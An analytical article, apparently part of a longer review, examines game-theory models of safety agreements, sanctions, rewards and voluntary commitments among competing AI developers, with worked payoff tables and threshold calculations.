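The table compares groups of five and ten, with r and all the costs unchanged.

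| | Group of 5 | Group of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction is risk-dominant over outsiders if ψ is below | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Restriction beats refusal if ψ is below | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Highest restriction cost at which full exclusion beats refusal | 3.3 | 5.9 |

Refusal (AVOID) works less well in a large group because a single outsider stops the whole group from going ahead. If half the population are outsiders, a proposer has a 6 per cent chance that its four partners are all willing, but only a 0.2 per cent chance with nine partners. Restriction (RESTRICT) lets the willing members go ahead, and in a larger group more of them share its cost. In the simulations of Han and colleagues, RESTRICT eventually overtakes AVOID as the group grows, even when the cost of restriction is high.

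The first row moves the other way, however. With r fixed, a contributor in a larger group gets back less of each unit it puts in, so outsiders have a bigger advantage and the restriction has to be tighter. A larger group makes restriction better compared with refusal, but not necessarily good enough. The model also assumes that watching ten players costs no more in total than watching five. This might be true of a computer system that checks credentials, but it is unlikely to be true of inspectors who visit data centres.

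### Refusal as a threat

The case for refusal at ψ = 1 depends on players actually calling the project off. In the evolutionary model they do so automatically, because it is part of their strategy. Players who calculate their payoffs would hesitate. Once one of the five has refused to sign, the other four can still earn about 1.3 each by going ahead, but nothing by carrying out the threat. Even two willing players would come out slightly ahead. An outsider who expects the others to go ahead stays out and collects 2.4. If it believed the threat, it would sign and contribute, because that would earn it 2 instead of nothing.

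Zero is also an optimistic estimate of what happens when developers abandon shared safety investment. Suppose instead that everyone in a group that fails to produce the good loses an amount L in a disaster. The comparison between AVOID and RESTRICT stays the same however large L is, because L cancels out of the condition. In a mixed group under AVOID, proposers and outsiders both lose L, so neither gains an advantage over the other. A group made up entirely of outsiders loses L whichever policy the proposers follow elsewhere.

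The cancellation seriously weakens this result as advice. Players who copy whoever does better respond to differences in payoff, and a disaster that hits everyone equally creates none. They can therefore come to favour a policy that leads every mixed group to disaster over one that lets mixed groups avoid it. There is only one group of frontier developers, and if at least one of them refuses to sign, that group is mixed and the disaster under such a policy would affect the whole world.

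A race makes the threat more credible, because the members do better by carrying it out. With the prize of 10, four careful developers facing one racer net 1.4 each before the costs of the agreement. If they drop their precautions and race as well, all five split the prize and get 2 each. The outsider would get 12.4 if the others stayed careful, 4 if it joined them, and 2 if everyone raced, so a believable threat to race would persuade it to join. The drawback is that carrying out the threat would cause the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

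The risk of disaster then weakens the threat again. In the earlier illustration, the chance of at least one disaster was 23 per cent with one careless developer and 67 per cent with five. With those numbers, the four members do better as a group by staying careful if each developer would lose more than about 1.4 in a disaster. An outsider therefore has less reason to believe that the members would risk a disaster when the losses from it would be greater.

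Members could try to make their threat to race credible again by binding themselves to carry it out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the ability to make credible commitments as dual-use, because it can support cooperation but can also prevent recourse in high-stakes situations and enable extortion and brinkmanship. A developer that had bound itself to race after any refusal could not reconsider if the refusal turned out to be a misunderstanding, or if the outsider had not believed the threat.

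Threatening to leave is more attractive when leaving protects a player from harm. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, describe leaving a partnership as a possible threat against free-riders, but a developer that leaves an agreement is still exposed to its rivals' unsafe systems. Even where leaving is harmless, it can displace cooperation. In the two-player model of *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025), the option to leave makes players more willing to accept a commitment, but most of them then leave instead of cooperating, so signatures alone would be a poor measure of success. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021) treats participation and compliance as separate problems and concludes that securing participation matters as much as improving compliance.

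### Going ahead with enough participants

AVOID requires unanimity, which gives every player a veto. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2017) relax this requirement in *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*. Their proposers go ahead if at least F of the group's N members, including themselves, agree to contribute, and otherwise call the project off. AVOID is the special case F = N. The proposers do not restrict access to the benefits, so members who refuse to commit still receive a full share when the project goes ahead.

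Treaties often take effect only after a minimum number of parties ratify them. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed at least 55 parties, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed at least 11. The convention protecting the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic needed all of its negotiating parties.

The conditions for beating cheats and commitment free-riders are the same as before. Against outsiders, the condition becomes

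ε ≤ (r + F − N − 1)c / (H_N − H_(F−1))

where ε is the cost of arranging the agreement. With five players and r = 3, this limit is 10 for F = 5, 2.2 for F = 4, and zero for F = 3. At a cost of 0.25, only a minimum of four or five participants works.

A minimum of four members works even though a lone outsider gets 2.4 while the members of its group net only 1.34 each. Groups with two or more outsiders produce nothing for anybody, while in groups of five members each nets 1.95. Across the cases in which the project goes ahead, the payoffs add up to 3.29 for members and 2.4 for outsiders. With a minimum of three, an outsider also gets 1.8 in groups with two outsiders, and the totals become 4.00 for members and 4.20 for outsiders.

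The formula's numerator is positive only if the number of outsiders that the agreement tolerates, N − F, is less than r − 1. With r = 3, an agreement can tolerate only one outsider, whether the group has five members or a hundred. A low minimum is therefore safe against free-riding only when the good is very productive, even though it may look like a practical way to get many developers started.

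In the simulations, proposers do best with a minimum of four when r = 3 and the cost is 0.25. The best minimum is higher if the good is less productive or the agreement costs more to arrange, and the size of the compensation hardly affects it. Han and colleagues also let an agreement run for several rounds and add a second threshold. Proposers continue as long as at least that many members actually contribute; otherwise, they claim compensation and stop. In short agreements, members can tolerate some cheating. With r = 3 and agreements of more than about 40 rounds, they need to be as strict about actual contributions as they were about signatures, presumably because a cheat they tolerate can keep benefiting in every remaining round.

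Developers that act on their payoffs must choose between two imperfect rules. If all five must sign, each has a reason to do so because its refusal would stop the project, but a single developer that refuses regardless will stop it for everyone. If only four must sign, the project can survive one refusal, but every developer would like to be the one that stays out, because that developer gets 2.4 while each of the others gets 1.34. They might spend a long time waiting for each other to sign. For a dangerous technology, that delay could matter as much as the final number of members.

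A different model also favours high minimums. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (Flores and Han, 2024) places 10,000 players on a grid, where each plays in groups of five with its neighbours and copies only them. If too few sign, the players still play and can change what they do. Low minimums favour players who do not sign, while high minimums favour signers, including those who cheat, so a penalty for cheating applies more often and has more effect. Cooperation is most common when the minimum is four or five and the penalty is strong. With a weaker penalty, a minimum of about three can sustain some cooperation. Cooperators on this grid are protected because players copy only their neighbours, which has no obvious counterpart among a few companies that all watch one another.

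### Promises to match the others

A minimum participation rule still gives each player a yes-or-no decision. A developer could instead promise an amount that depends on what the others contribute. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-player version of this problem, no unconditional commitment by one player leads to mutual cooperation. A developer whose rival is already bound to contribute can still do better by defecting. The rival can remove that opportunity by promising to contribute only if the developer does.

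*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) describes how such promises could be combined. Each player chooses a reaction function, a rule that gives its own investment for every combination of investments by the others. The outcome must be a fixed point, a set of investments that satisfies every player's rule. Players could submit their rules as smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that nobody can alter after deployment, and deposit the most they might have to pay. A coordinating program would then find a fixed point, transfer the money, and return the rest.

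For public goods, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend that each player match the average investment of the others, rounded down to a whole unit. Suppose each of five players can invest between 0 and 10 units, and each unit returns 0.6 to every player, as in the game with r = 3. If all five use the rule, everyone investing 10 is a fixed point, and each nets 20. If one player instead fixes its investment at 9, the average the others must match falls below 10, so they drop to 9 and everyone nets 18.

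Suppose one player commits to investing nothing, whatever the others do. If the other four start at 10, each of them sees an average of 7.5 and must drop to 7. The average is then 5.25, so they drop to 5, then to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. The program calculates this before any money moves, so the willing players lose no deposits, but they also get no public good.

The rule deters a defector who cares about its payoff, since it would get 0 instead of 20. If a defector will never invest, the rule has the same effect as AVOID. The rule effectively turns a total-effort good into a weakest-link good.

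Gudmundsson and Hougaard derive the rule from three requirements. A player must never invest less because others invest more. Its reaction must depend only on what affects its own payoff, here the others' total investment. And when the others all follow a common rule, whatever it is, the player must do at least as well as it would by following that rule too. Only matching the others' average, rounded up or down, meets all three requirements. Gudmundsson and Hougaard prefer rounding down because rounding up is easy to exploit. In the example, if one player invests 7, each of the others faces an average of 9.25 and rounds it up to 10, so the player who invested 7 nets 21.2 instead of 20.

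They also prove that rounding down gives the highest total welfare among rules that never leave a player worse off than if nobody invested. The theorem applies only when investment is barely worthwhile. With five players and a maximum investment of 10, each unit invested must return between 0.2 and 0.204 to every player. If each unit returned 0.6, the four willing players could keep investing 10 each without the fifth and still make a net gain of 14 each. The table compares this with other responses to a player who never invests.

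| Response of the other four | Each invests | Each nets | The defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the average, rounded down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Match the average, rounded up | 3 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Cut investment to 8 | 8 | 11.2 | 19.2 |
| Carry on at 10 | 10 | 14 | 24 |

Carrying on rewards the defector, who would have netted only 20 by joining. A modest cut is enough to remove that reward. If the four promise to invest 10 when everyone does and 8 when one player refuses, refusing earns 19.2, slightly less than joining. If the fifth player refuses anyway, most of the good is still provided. This milder promise fails Gudmundsson and Hougaard's third requirement, and it leaves little margin. A defector who gained more than 0.8 from moving faster would still refuse, whereas a total collapse would deter anyone who gained less than 20. In a race for a large prize, a partial cut in safety spending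 would do little to deter the leader.

Another reason for caution is that everyone investing nothing is also a fixed point of the recommended rule. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that each player judges a set of rules by the fixed point it likes best, and they prove that with at least four players, for any outcome, some set of rules can support it. Their three requirements narrow down the possibilities. They also ran four-player simulations in which slightly altered copies of rules that earned a lot replaced rules that earned little. A population that started with pure free-riding ended up investing at high levels, with rules close to matching the average, rounded down. But the program always chose the highest fixed point, and free-riders could change their rule. A developer that refuses for reasons outside the game, such as a government's orders, would not adapt in this way.

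A joint fund for safety research could use matching promises more or less as the model describes, because a program can hold deposits and pay them out. Promises to slow down are harder to enforce this way. A smart contract can check that a payment arrived, but it would need reliable information from outside the blockchain to verify that a developer had delayed a training run. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that future AI agents able to develop AI or run AI companies could commit not to build systems above certain capability thresholds without sufficient safeguards, so long as others do the same, but notes that users might find ways around such commitments. Contracts also don't bind developers that decline to submit them.

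## Sanctions on unsafe developers in a model of the AI race

Unlike an agreement, a sanction can apply to developers that refuse to sign, if someone can impose it. Evolutionary models of AI races can show how severe a sanction on developers that skip precautions must be, and when it does more harm than good.

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), shows how much the danger depends on the number of competitors and the enmity between them. In it, N teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's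 success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

A team that lowers its safety level is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a disaster probability of 1 − μ/(eN) for N teams, or zero if μ is at least eN. If μ and the enmity e are both 1, the probability is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity reduces these figures to 0 and 60 per cent.

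The race is more dangerous when teams know everyone's capabilities. In the same example, the risk rises to 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in their model harms every team equally. Teams in the model also cannot punish each other for skimping on safety.

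### A race in rounds

In *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues model the race over many rounds and let developers copy each other's strategies. Two developers each need W steps of progress to reach supremacy in some field of AI. A Safe developer pays c per round for precautions and advances one step. An Unsafe developer pays nothing and advances s steps per round (s > 1), so it finishes in W/s rounds.

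In each round the developers divide a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first also collects a prize B, which the developers split if they tie. An Unsafe developer that wins or ties loses everything with probability p. The table gives each developer's average payoff per round, before accounting for the chance that someone detects unsafe work.

| | Against a Safe rival | Against an Unsafe rival |
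|---|---|---|
| Safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Unsafe | (1 − p)[sB/W + sb/(s + 1)] | (1 − p)[sB/(2W) + b/2] |

Han and colleagues mostly use c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000. A short race takes 100 steps, so the prize is worth 100 per round while the market is worth only 4. With these numbers, the payoffs at three levels of risk are:

| Disaster probability | Safe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
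|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 0.6 | 137.2 | 69.3 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 0.6 | 61.0 | 30.8 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |

At a risk of 0.1, two Unsafe developers earn more than two Safe ones, and copying also leads developers to Unsafe. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone. At 0.9, in the compliance zone, two Safe developers earn more and copying leads to Safe. At 0.6, in the dilemma zone between them, two Safe developers still earn more than two Unsafe ones, but Unsafe is risk-dominant because its payoffs sum to 91.8, compared with 51.6 for Safe.

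### Where the dilemma zone begins and ends

The prize is so large in a short race that one can drop every term without B. Two Safe developers then do better than two Unsafe ones when

B/(2W) > (1 − p) · sB/(2W), which gives p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe is risk-dominant over Unsafe when

B/(2W) > (1 − p)[sB/W + sB/(2W)], which gives p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 appears because an Unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a Safe rival and half of it against an Unsafe one, which adds up to three halves. A Safe developer wins only half the prize, and only against another Safe developer. For s = 1.5, the dilemma zone runs from 0.33 to 0.78. Keeping the small terms moves these limits by less than one percentage point.

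Developers that calculate their best move behave differently within the zone. A developer facing a Safe rival does better by staying Safe if p is above about 0.67. Between 0.67 and 0.78, two developers that could verify each other's precautions would therefore have no reason to race. Below 0.67, each would race even if it knew the other would not, so verification alone would fail and only a penalty or a smaller prize could restrain them. A developer facing an Unsafe rival does better by racing unless disaster is almost certain, because it would lose the prize anyway by staying Safe.

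The innovation zone depends on how the model rewards speed. Two Unsafe developers win the same prize as two Safe ones, but sooner. Over the whole race, each developer nets 5,100 if both are Safe, and 5,133 if both are Unsafe and no disaster happens. Unsafe development looks much better only because the model divides these totals by the number of rounds, which is 100 for the Safe pair and 67 for the Unsafe pair.

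This makes sense if the developers can start another race afterwards, or if customers badly need the product soon. For a single race that settles who dominates AI, total payoffs seem a better measure. By that measure, Safe is better for both developers at any risk above 1 per cent, but copying still leads to Unsafe until the risk reaches about two thirds. The dilemma zone then covers almost the entire innovation zone.

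### Why reciprocity fails in a short race

In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by copying each other's last move. Han and colleagues add a conditional strategy that plays Safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. It works well in a race of a million rounds, where the prize averages only 0.01 per round and market income decides the outcome.

At a risk of 0.6, two Safe developers in this long race earn 1 each per round, and two Unsafe developers earn 0.8 each. An Unsafe developer can still exploit one that is always Safe, earning 0.96 while the Safe developer earns 0.6. Against a conditional developer, it has this advantage for only one round in a million, so it earns about 0.8. Two conditional developers earn 1 each.

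In the 100-step race, the first round decides the winner. The Unsafe developer advances 1.5 steps while the conditional one advances 1. Even after the conditional developer retaliates, both move at the same speed, so the Unsafe developer keeps its half-step lead and wins the whole prize. Adding the conditional strategy lowers the risk at which safety spreads only slightly, from 0.775 to 0.769.

Fines based on current income have little effect in a short race for a similar reason. In the full model, a developer caught working unsafely earns nothing in that round. A 50 per cent chance of detection in each round reduces an Unsafe developer's payoff against a Safe rival from 152.4 to 151.2, before accounting for the risk of disaster. Han and colleagues also let detection cost the developer its income in later rounds, but this does not change the result in short races because the developer can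 still win the prize.

In long races, detection can deter too much risk-taking. With the same 50 per cent chance of detection, Safe spreads at any level of risk, although two Unsafe developers would earn more than two Safe ones when the risk is below 0.33. Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking in these races.

They find a similar gap without any detection, since the conditional strategy spreads above a risk of 0.25 while two Unsafe developers earn more up to 0.5. However, this gap comes from the questionable assumption that a conditional developer's payoff against an Unsafe rival includes no risk of disaster, even though the conditional developer is itself Unsafe in every round but the first. If it ran the same risk as its rival, both limits would be 0.5 and the gap would disappear.

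It is uncertain whether frontier AI is a short race of this kind. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for focusing on winner-takes-all races. It mentions shared safety benchmarks and the Windfall Clause, a proposal to spread extraordinary AI profits more broadly, as ways to favour cooperation. In the short race at a risk of 0.6, the prize would have to shrink from 10,000 to about 340 before the conditional strategy could spread, even ignoring that strategy's own risk. This is less than the 400 the market pays out over 100 rounds, so modest profit-sharing would not be enough. Widespread belief in a decisive prize may also be enough to start a race, since, as Han and colleagues note, such a belief can make the race real through its consequences.

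### Slowing down an unsafe rival

Since speed decides short races, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, study sanctions that slow developers down. They add punishers, which are always Safe and slow any rival that was Unsafe in the previous round. A punisher might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate. Imposing the sanction also slows the punisher somewhat.

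Suppose a sanction costs both developers the same amount of speed, x, and x is smaller than s. Punishers are then risk-dominant over Unsafe developers when

p > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/T), where T = (W − x)/(s − x)

and T is the number of rounds that the sanctioned developer needs to finish. For the short race this gives:

| Speed each developer loses | Unsafe developer's remaining speed | Rounds it needs | Punishers are risk-dominant above a risk of |
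|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 395 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0 | never finishes | 0.33 |

A sanction can help in this model even if it greatly reduces the punisher's own payoff. Han and colleagues contrast this with ordinary public goods games, where punishment promotes cooperation only if the punisher loses much less than the target. A sanction that stops both developers completely makes punishers risk-dominant throughout the dilemma zone, because an Unsafe developer can then win a prize only against other Unsafe developers.

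The partial sanctions in the table are less useful than they look, because the Unsafe developer still wins every race that finishes. The sanctions lower its payoff per round only by delaying its win. If total payoffs matter more than payoffs per round, a delayed prize is almost as good as an early one, and these sanctions achieve little until they stop the race altogether, which would require the punisher to give up its own progress.

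A sanction can change who wins the race if it slows the target more than the punisher. If it reduces the punisher's speed by 0.1 steps per round and the Unsafe developer's by 0.7, the punisher advances 0.9 steps per round and the Unsafe developer 0.8, so the punisher overtakes its rival and wins the prize. The punisher's payoff then averages about 91 per round and the Unsafe developer's about 2. In the simulations, sanctions that slow the target a lot and the punisher only a little reduce unsafe development most in the dilemma zone.

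A sanction like this could deter a developer even if nobody can exclude it from the benefits of safety, because its rivals may still be able to keep it from winning the prize. This only works if someone can slow that developer without losing much speed themselves. Refusing to collaborate may do little to slow a developer that has its own researchers, data and computing power.

Sanctions lead to the same kind of cycle as agreements. When nobody is Unsafe, developers that are always Safe but never punish earn as much as punishers and can replace them by chance, which lets Unsafe developers return.

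### Over-regulation when the risk is unknown

An effective sanction can also move developers to Safe when they would be better off staying Unsafe. At a risk of 0.1, two Unsafe developers earn 69.3 each per round and two Safe ones earn 51. If a punisher can overtake its rival as in the example above, punishers are still risk-dominant, and the change to Safe lowers each developer's payoff by 18.3 per round. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. In their simulations, it occurs when sanctions are highly efficient, which is also when they work best in the dilemma zone.

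A regulator cannot tell from developers' behaviour whether a sanction would help. When developers copy one another, they all end up developing unsafely whether the risk of disaster is 0.1 or 0.6, so a regulator who sees this can infer only that the risk is probably below 0.78. Disasters would provide better evidence, but the regulator wants to act before they happen. Han notes that the data needed to estimate the risk are usually missing early in a technology's development.

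The regulator can still make a reasonable choice without knowing the exact risk, p. Two Unsafe developers' expected payoff falls at a constant rate as p rises, so only the average of the regulator's estimates matters. If safety costs no more than in the model, a sanction that makes everyone Safe is worthwhile when that average is above 0.34. A regulator that considers 0.1 and 0.6 equally likely has an average of 0.35, which is just high enough to justify the sanction.

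This calculation counts only the developers' payoffs, as does the model's measure of social welfare. If each disaster also harmed bystanders ten times as much as it harmed the developer, the limit would fall from 0.34 to 0.03. Safe development would then be better for society in most of the innovation zone, and sanctions that look like over-regulation in the model would be justified.

Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown. A rewarder is Safe and increases the speed of any rival that was Safe in the previous round, at some cost to its own speed. If the reward adds g to the rival's speed and costs the rewarder x, rewarders are risk-dominant over Unsafe developers when

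p > 1 − (1 + g − x)/(3s).

A reward that gives the recipient 3 and takes 1.5 from the giver lowers the limit from 0.78 to 0.44. But rewarders do not last, because a developer that is always Safe can accept the reward, give nothing back and win the race. Rewards mainly help always-Safe developers replace Unsafe ones. In the innovation zone, Unsafe developers then replace the always-Safe ones, so rewards do not suppress risk-taking there.

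In the dilemma zone, rewards usually reduce unsafe development less than sanctions do. They work better only when they are large and speed up the recipient much more than they slow the rewarder. When both are available, punishers drive out rewarders and the result is similar to that of sanctions alone. Han and colleagues therefore prefer sanctions for technologies already known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft, medical products and biotechnology.

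The advice to use rewards under uncertainty is convincing if the worst likely mistake is a delayed product. If a catastrophe is possible, a policy that leaves all the risk-taking of the innovation zone in place is hard to call safer. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, favours avoiding over-regulation in a different way, by sanctioning only developers that voluntarily pledged to be Safe.

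### Wider disasters and more developers

The main limitation of the base model is that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. Precautions protect nobody else, so safety is not strictly a public good, and an Unsafe developer hurts its rivals by beating them to the prize. Han and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that AI risk falls more directly on individual developers and users than climate risk does. That is plausible for a faulty product, but not for a catastrophe. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and they acknowledge that many real safety failures harm other developers or society.

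Han and colleagues also tested a variant of the model in which an Unsafe developer's disaster destroys a fraction γ of a Safe rival's payoff. In short races, the three zones do not move, even if γ = 1 and the rival loses its whole payoff. This result offers limited reassurance because a Safe developer facing an Unsafe one has already lost the prize and earns only 0.6 per round, so it has almost no payoff left to lose. The variant does not include damage to the developer's existing business or loss of human life.

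In this variant, a disaster at one Unsafe developer does not harm the other. If their risks were independent and either disaster ruined both, two Safe developers would do better than two Unsafe ones once each Unsafe developer's risk exceeded 0.18, instead of 0.33.

Shared harm does make unsafe development more common in long races. The risk above which the conditional strategy is risk-dominant over Unsafe rises from 0.25 at γ = 0 to 0.33 at γ = 0.5 and 0.5 at γ = 1. The Unsafe developer loses as much as before, but its careful rival now loses too, so being careful gives less of an advantage.

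Adding developers has a larger effect in short races. The risk above which everyone is better off Safe remains 1 − 1/s, but Safe spreads only when

p > 1 − 1/(N · H_N · s), where H_N is again 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

With N developers, a Safe one gets a share of the prize only if all the others are Safe too, and that share is 1/N. An Unsafe developer gets a share in every possible group, and the whole prize if it is the only one. For s = 1.5, the upper limit of the dilemma zone rises quickly:

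| Developers | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 to 0.98 |

With five developers, even a 90 per cent chance of losing everything would not stop unsafe development from spreading. Reciprocity also becomes more fragile in a larger group, because a conditional developer is Safe only if everyone was Safe in the previous round, so a single racer makes all the conditional developers race. The 2021 study considers sanctions only between two developers, so it does not settle which of several rivals would accept a loss to slow the racer down.

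Unequal influence could make the problem easier to manage. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (2022) varies the model so that a few developers have many connections and most have few. The conflict between individual and collective interests is then much smaller, and a regulator can influence the whole population by intervening with a minority. This may describe the wider AI industry, where many small companies follow a few large ones, but it is less helpful for dealing with the few developers at the frontier.

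## Voluntary safety commitments with penalties for breaking them

A regulator that slows down every unsafe developer must first judge whether the risk is high enough to justify doing so. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) look for a rule that doesn't require this judgement. In their model, developers choose whether to promise to be Safe, and only those that promise and then cheat face a penalty. A developer that openly refuses to promise can be Unsafe without punishment.

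The race is the same short two-player race as in the previous section (100 rounds, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000). The population has 100 developers, who copy each other with a selection intensity of 1. At that intensity, a developer almost always copies a rival that earns 5 more per round.

### The five strategies

Before a race, each of the two developers announces whether it commits to being Safe in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both commit. The model has five strategies, with the original labels in brackets:

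- Committed punishers (PS) sign, and are Safe if their rival signs too. If the rival then cheats, they slow it down at some cost to their own speed. If the rival refuses to sign, they play Unsafe.
- Non-punishing signatories (AS-in) do the same but never punish a cheat. They are second-order free-riders on the punishers.
- Cheats (AU-in) sign and always play Unsafe.
- Outsiders (AU-out) refuse to sign and always play Unsafe.
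- Independent safe developers (AS-out) refuse to sign but are always Safe.

Punishment starts in the round after a player breaks the commitment. Han and colleagues compare two versions. In both, the violator loses 1 step per round, while the punisher loses 0.3 steps per round in one version and 1 in the other. Signing can also carry a fee in every round, which the payoffs below leave out.

### Which strategy wins at each level of risk

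The most common strategy depends on the probability that an Unsafe developer suffers a disaster and loses everything.

| Risk of disaster | Most common strategy | Better for two developers |
|---|---|---|
| Low (below 0.33) | Outsiders | Both Unsafe |
| Middle (lower part of the dilemma zone) | Committed punishers | Both Safe |
| High (upper part of the dilemma zone and beyond) | Independent safe developers | Both Safe |

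The pattern is the same whether punishing others reduces a developer's own payoff a little or a lot, although a larger reduction lets some cheats survive and leaves more unsafe development in the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues also find similar results when developers respond ten times more or less strongly to payoffs.

The success of independent safe developers at high risk is hard to explain from the payoffs. At a risk of 0.9, committed punishers earn 51 per round against each other and 15.2 against an independent safe developer, whom they race. Independent safe developers earn 51 against each other and 0.6 against a punisher, so punishers are risk-dominant. However, once either strategy is established, it strongly resists single newcomers using the other. Both strategies also lead to everyone being Safe, so the difference matters little for safety.

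### How the agreement holds back outsiders

Nobody punishes outsiders in this model, yet they die out in the dilemma zone. The reason is that signatories race against them. At a risk of 0.6, the payoffs per round are:

| | Against a committed punisher | Against an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Committed punisher | 51 | 30.8 |
| Outsider | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| Independent safe developer | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When a single committed punisher appears in a population of outsiders, every rival refuses the agreement it offers, and it races like everyone else. It earns 30.8, the same as the outsiders, so its strategy can spread by chance. An independent safe developer in the same position would earn 0.6 and soon switch strategies.

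Once there are two committed punishers, they sometimes meet, sign, and earn 51 each. This raises their average payoff above that of the outsiders, who begin to copy them. An outsider still earns only 30.8 when nearly everyone else is a punisher, because it never meets a careful rival to overtake.

Punishers and outsiders always earn the same when they meet, so which one has the advantage depends on how well each does against its own kind. Committed punishers are therefore risk-dominant over outsiders exactly when two Safe developers do better than two Unsafe ones, which happens when the risk is above about 0.33. Below that, in the innovation zone, copying leads developers to become outsiders.

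This depends on the signatories' willingness to race. If committed punishers stayed Safe against outsiders, outsiders would remain risk-dominant until the risk reached 0.78, as in the base model. Announcing the commitment before the race also matters, because developers that retaliate only after a rival's first Unsafe move are too late to win the prize. When a rival refuses to sign, signatories know in time to start at the same speed.

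### Comparison with sanctions on everyone

When punishment applies to every unsafe developer, a punisher always plays Safe and tries to slow its rival down. The table gives the payoffs per round when a punisher meets a developer it punishes. These payoffs are the same whether that developer broke a promise or never made one.

| Risk and type of punishment | Punisher | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
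| 0.1, cheap | 71.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.1, costly | −1 | 49.1 |
| 0.6, cheap | 71.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.6, costly | −1 | 21.8 |

When developers can punish everyone with little loss to themselves, the result is over-regulation at a risk of 0.1, because the punisher overtakes its rival and wins the prize. With voluntary commitments, an unsafe developer can avoid punishment by refusing to sign, and developers that don't sign then replace the punishers.

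Costly punishment has the opposite weakness: at a risk of 0.6, universal punishment leaves much of the population Unsafe, because the punisher stops moving altogether and the slowed rival still wins. Commitments help because a punisher that meets an open outsider races instead of punishing, which earns it 30.8 rather than −1.

Cheats can still exploit costly punishment, but they tend not to last. Cheats and outsiders earn the same against one another, so outsiders can replace cheats by chance, and committed punishers can then replace the outsiders. A signing fee should make it easier for outsiders to replace cheats, since cheats pay it and outsiders don't. In the simulations with a risk of 0.6, commitments reduce unsafe development for most combinations of punishment cost and effect. At risks of 0.75 and 0.9, safe development is common with or without commitments.

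The voluntary scheme differs from the sanctions in Han and colleagues' earlier study in two ways. It exempts outsiders from punishment, and it lets punishers race against them. Much of the improvement in the dilemma zone comes from letting punishers race, so a compulsory rule might also do better if careful developers could respond to a violation by racing.

### Punishment by an institution

In another version, an institution outside the race punishes the cheats. Han and colleagues suggest the European Union or the United Nations as examples. No developer gives up speed to punish, so the committed punishers drop out and the other four strategies remain. The non-punishing signatories now hold back outsiders by racing against them, and the institution protects these signatories from cheats.

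Punishment by an institution removes a weakness that the model shares with the earlier ones. While nobody cheats, signatories who don't punish can by chance replace those who do, and cheats can then spread. An institution can last through a period without cheating, at least if someone continues to pay for it.

The results are otherwise similar. Commitments reduce unsafe development in the dilemma zone and leave outsiders free to take risks when the risk is lower, whereas institutional punishment that applies to everyone suppresses risk-taking even at low risk. Han and colleagues test sanctions that take 1 step or 0.5 steps per round from the offender. The smaller sanction causes less over-regulation when it applies to everyone, but it is also less effective in the dilemma zone because it only slows an unsafe developer to the speed of a careful one. If it starts after the first round, the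 offender keeps its early lead and wins.

### Four members and one outsider

Han and colleagues analyse only pairs of developers. They expect larger groups to complicate the model without changing its main message, and leave agreements among more than two developers to future work. The example below goes beyond their results, using the payoffs for several developers from their original race model and the same numbers as before.

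Suppose four of five developers sign and the fifth refuses. In a pair, the only possible partner has refused, so a committed developer gives up nothing by racing. The four members still have each other, and must decide whether to keep their agreement. At a risk of 0.6, each developer earns the following per round:

| | Each of the four | The fifth developer |
|---|---|---|
| All five sign and are Safe | 19.8 | 19.8 |
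| The four stay Safe, the fifth races | −0.3 | 60.4 |
| All five race | 12.3 | 12.3 |

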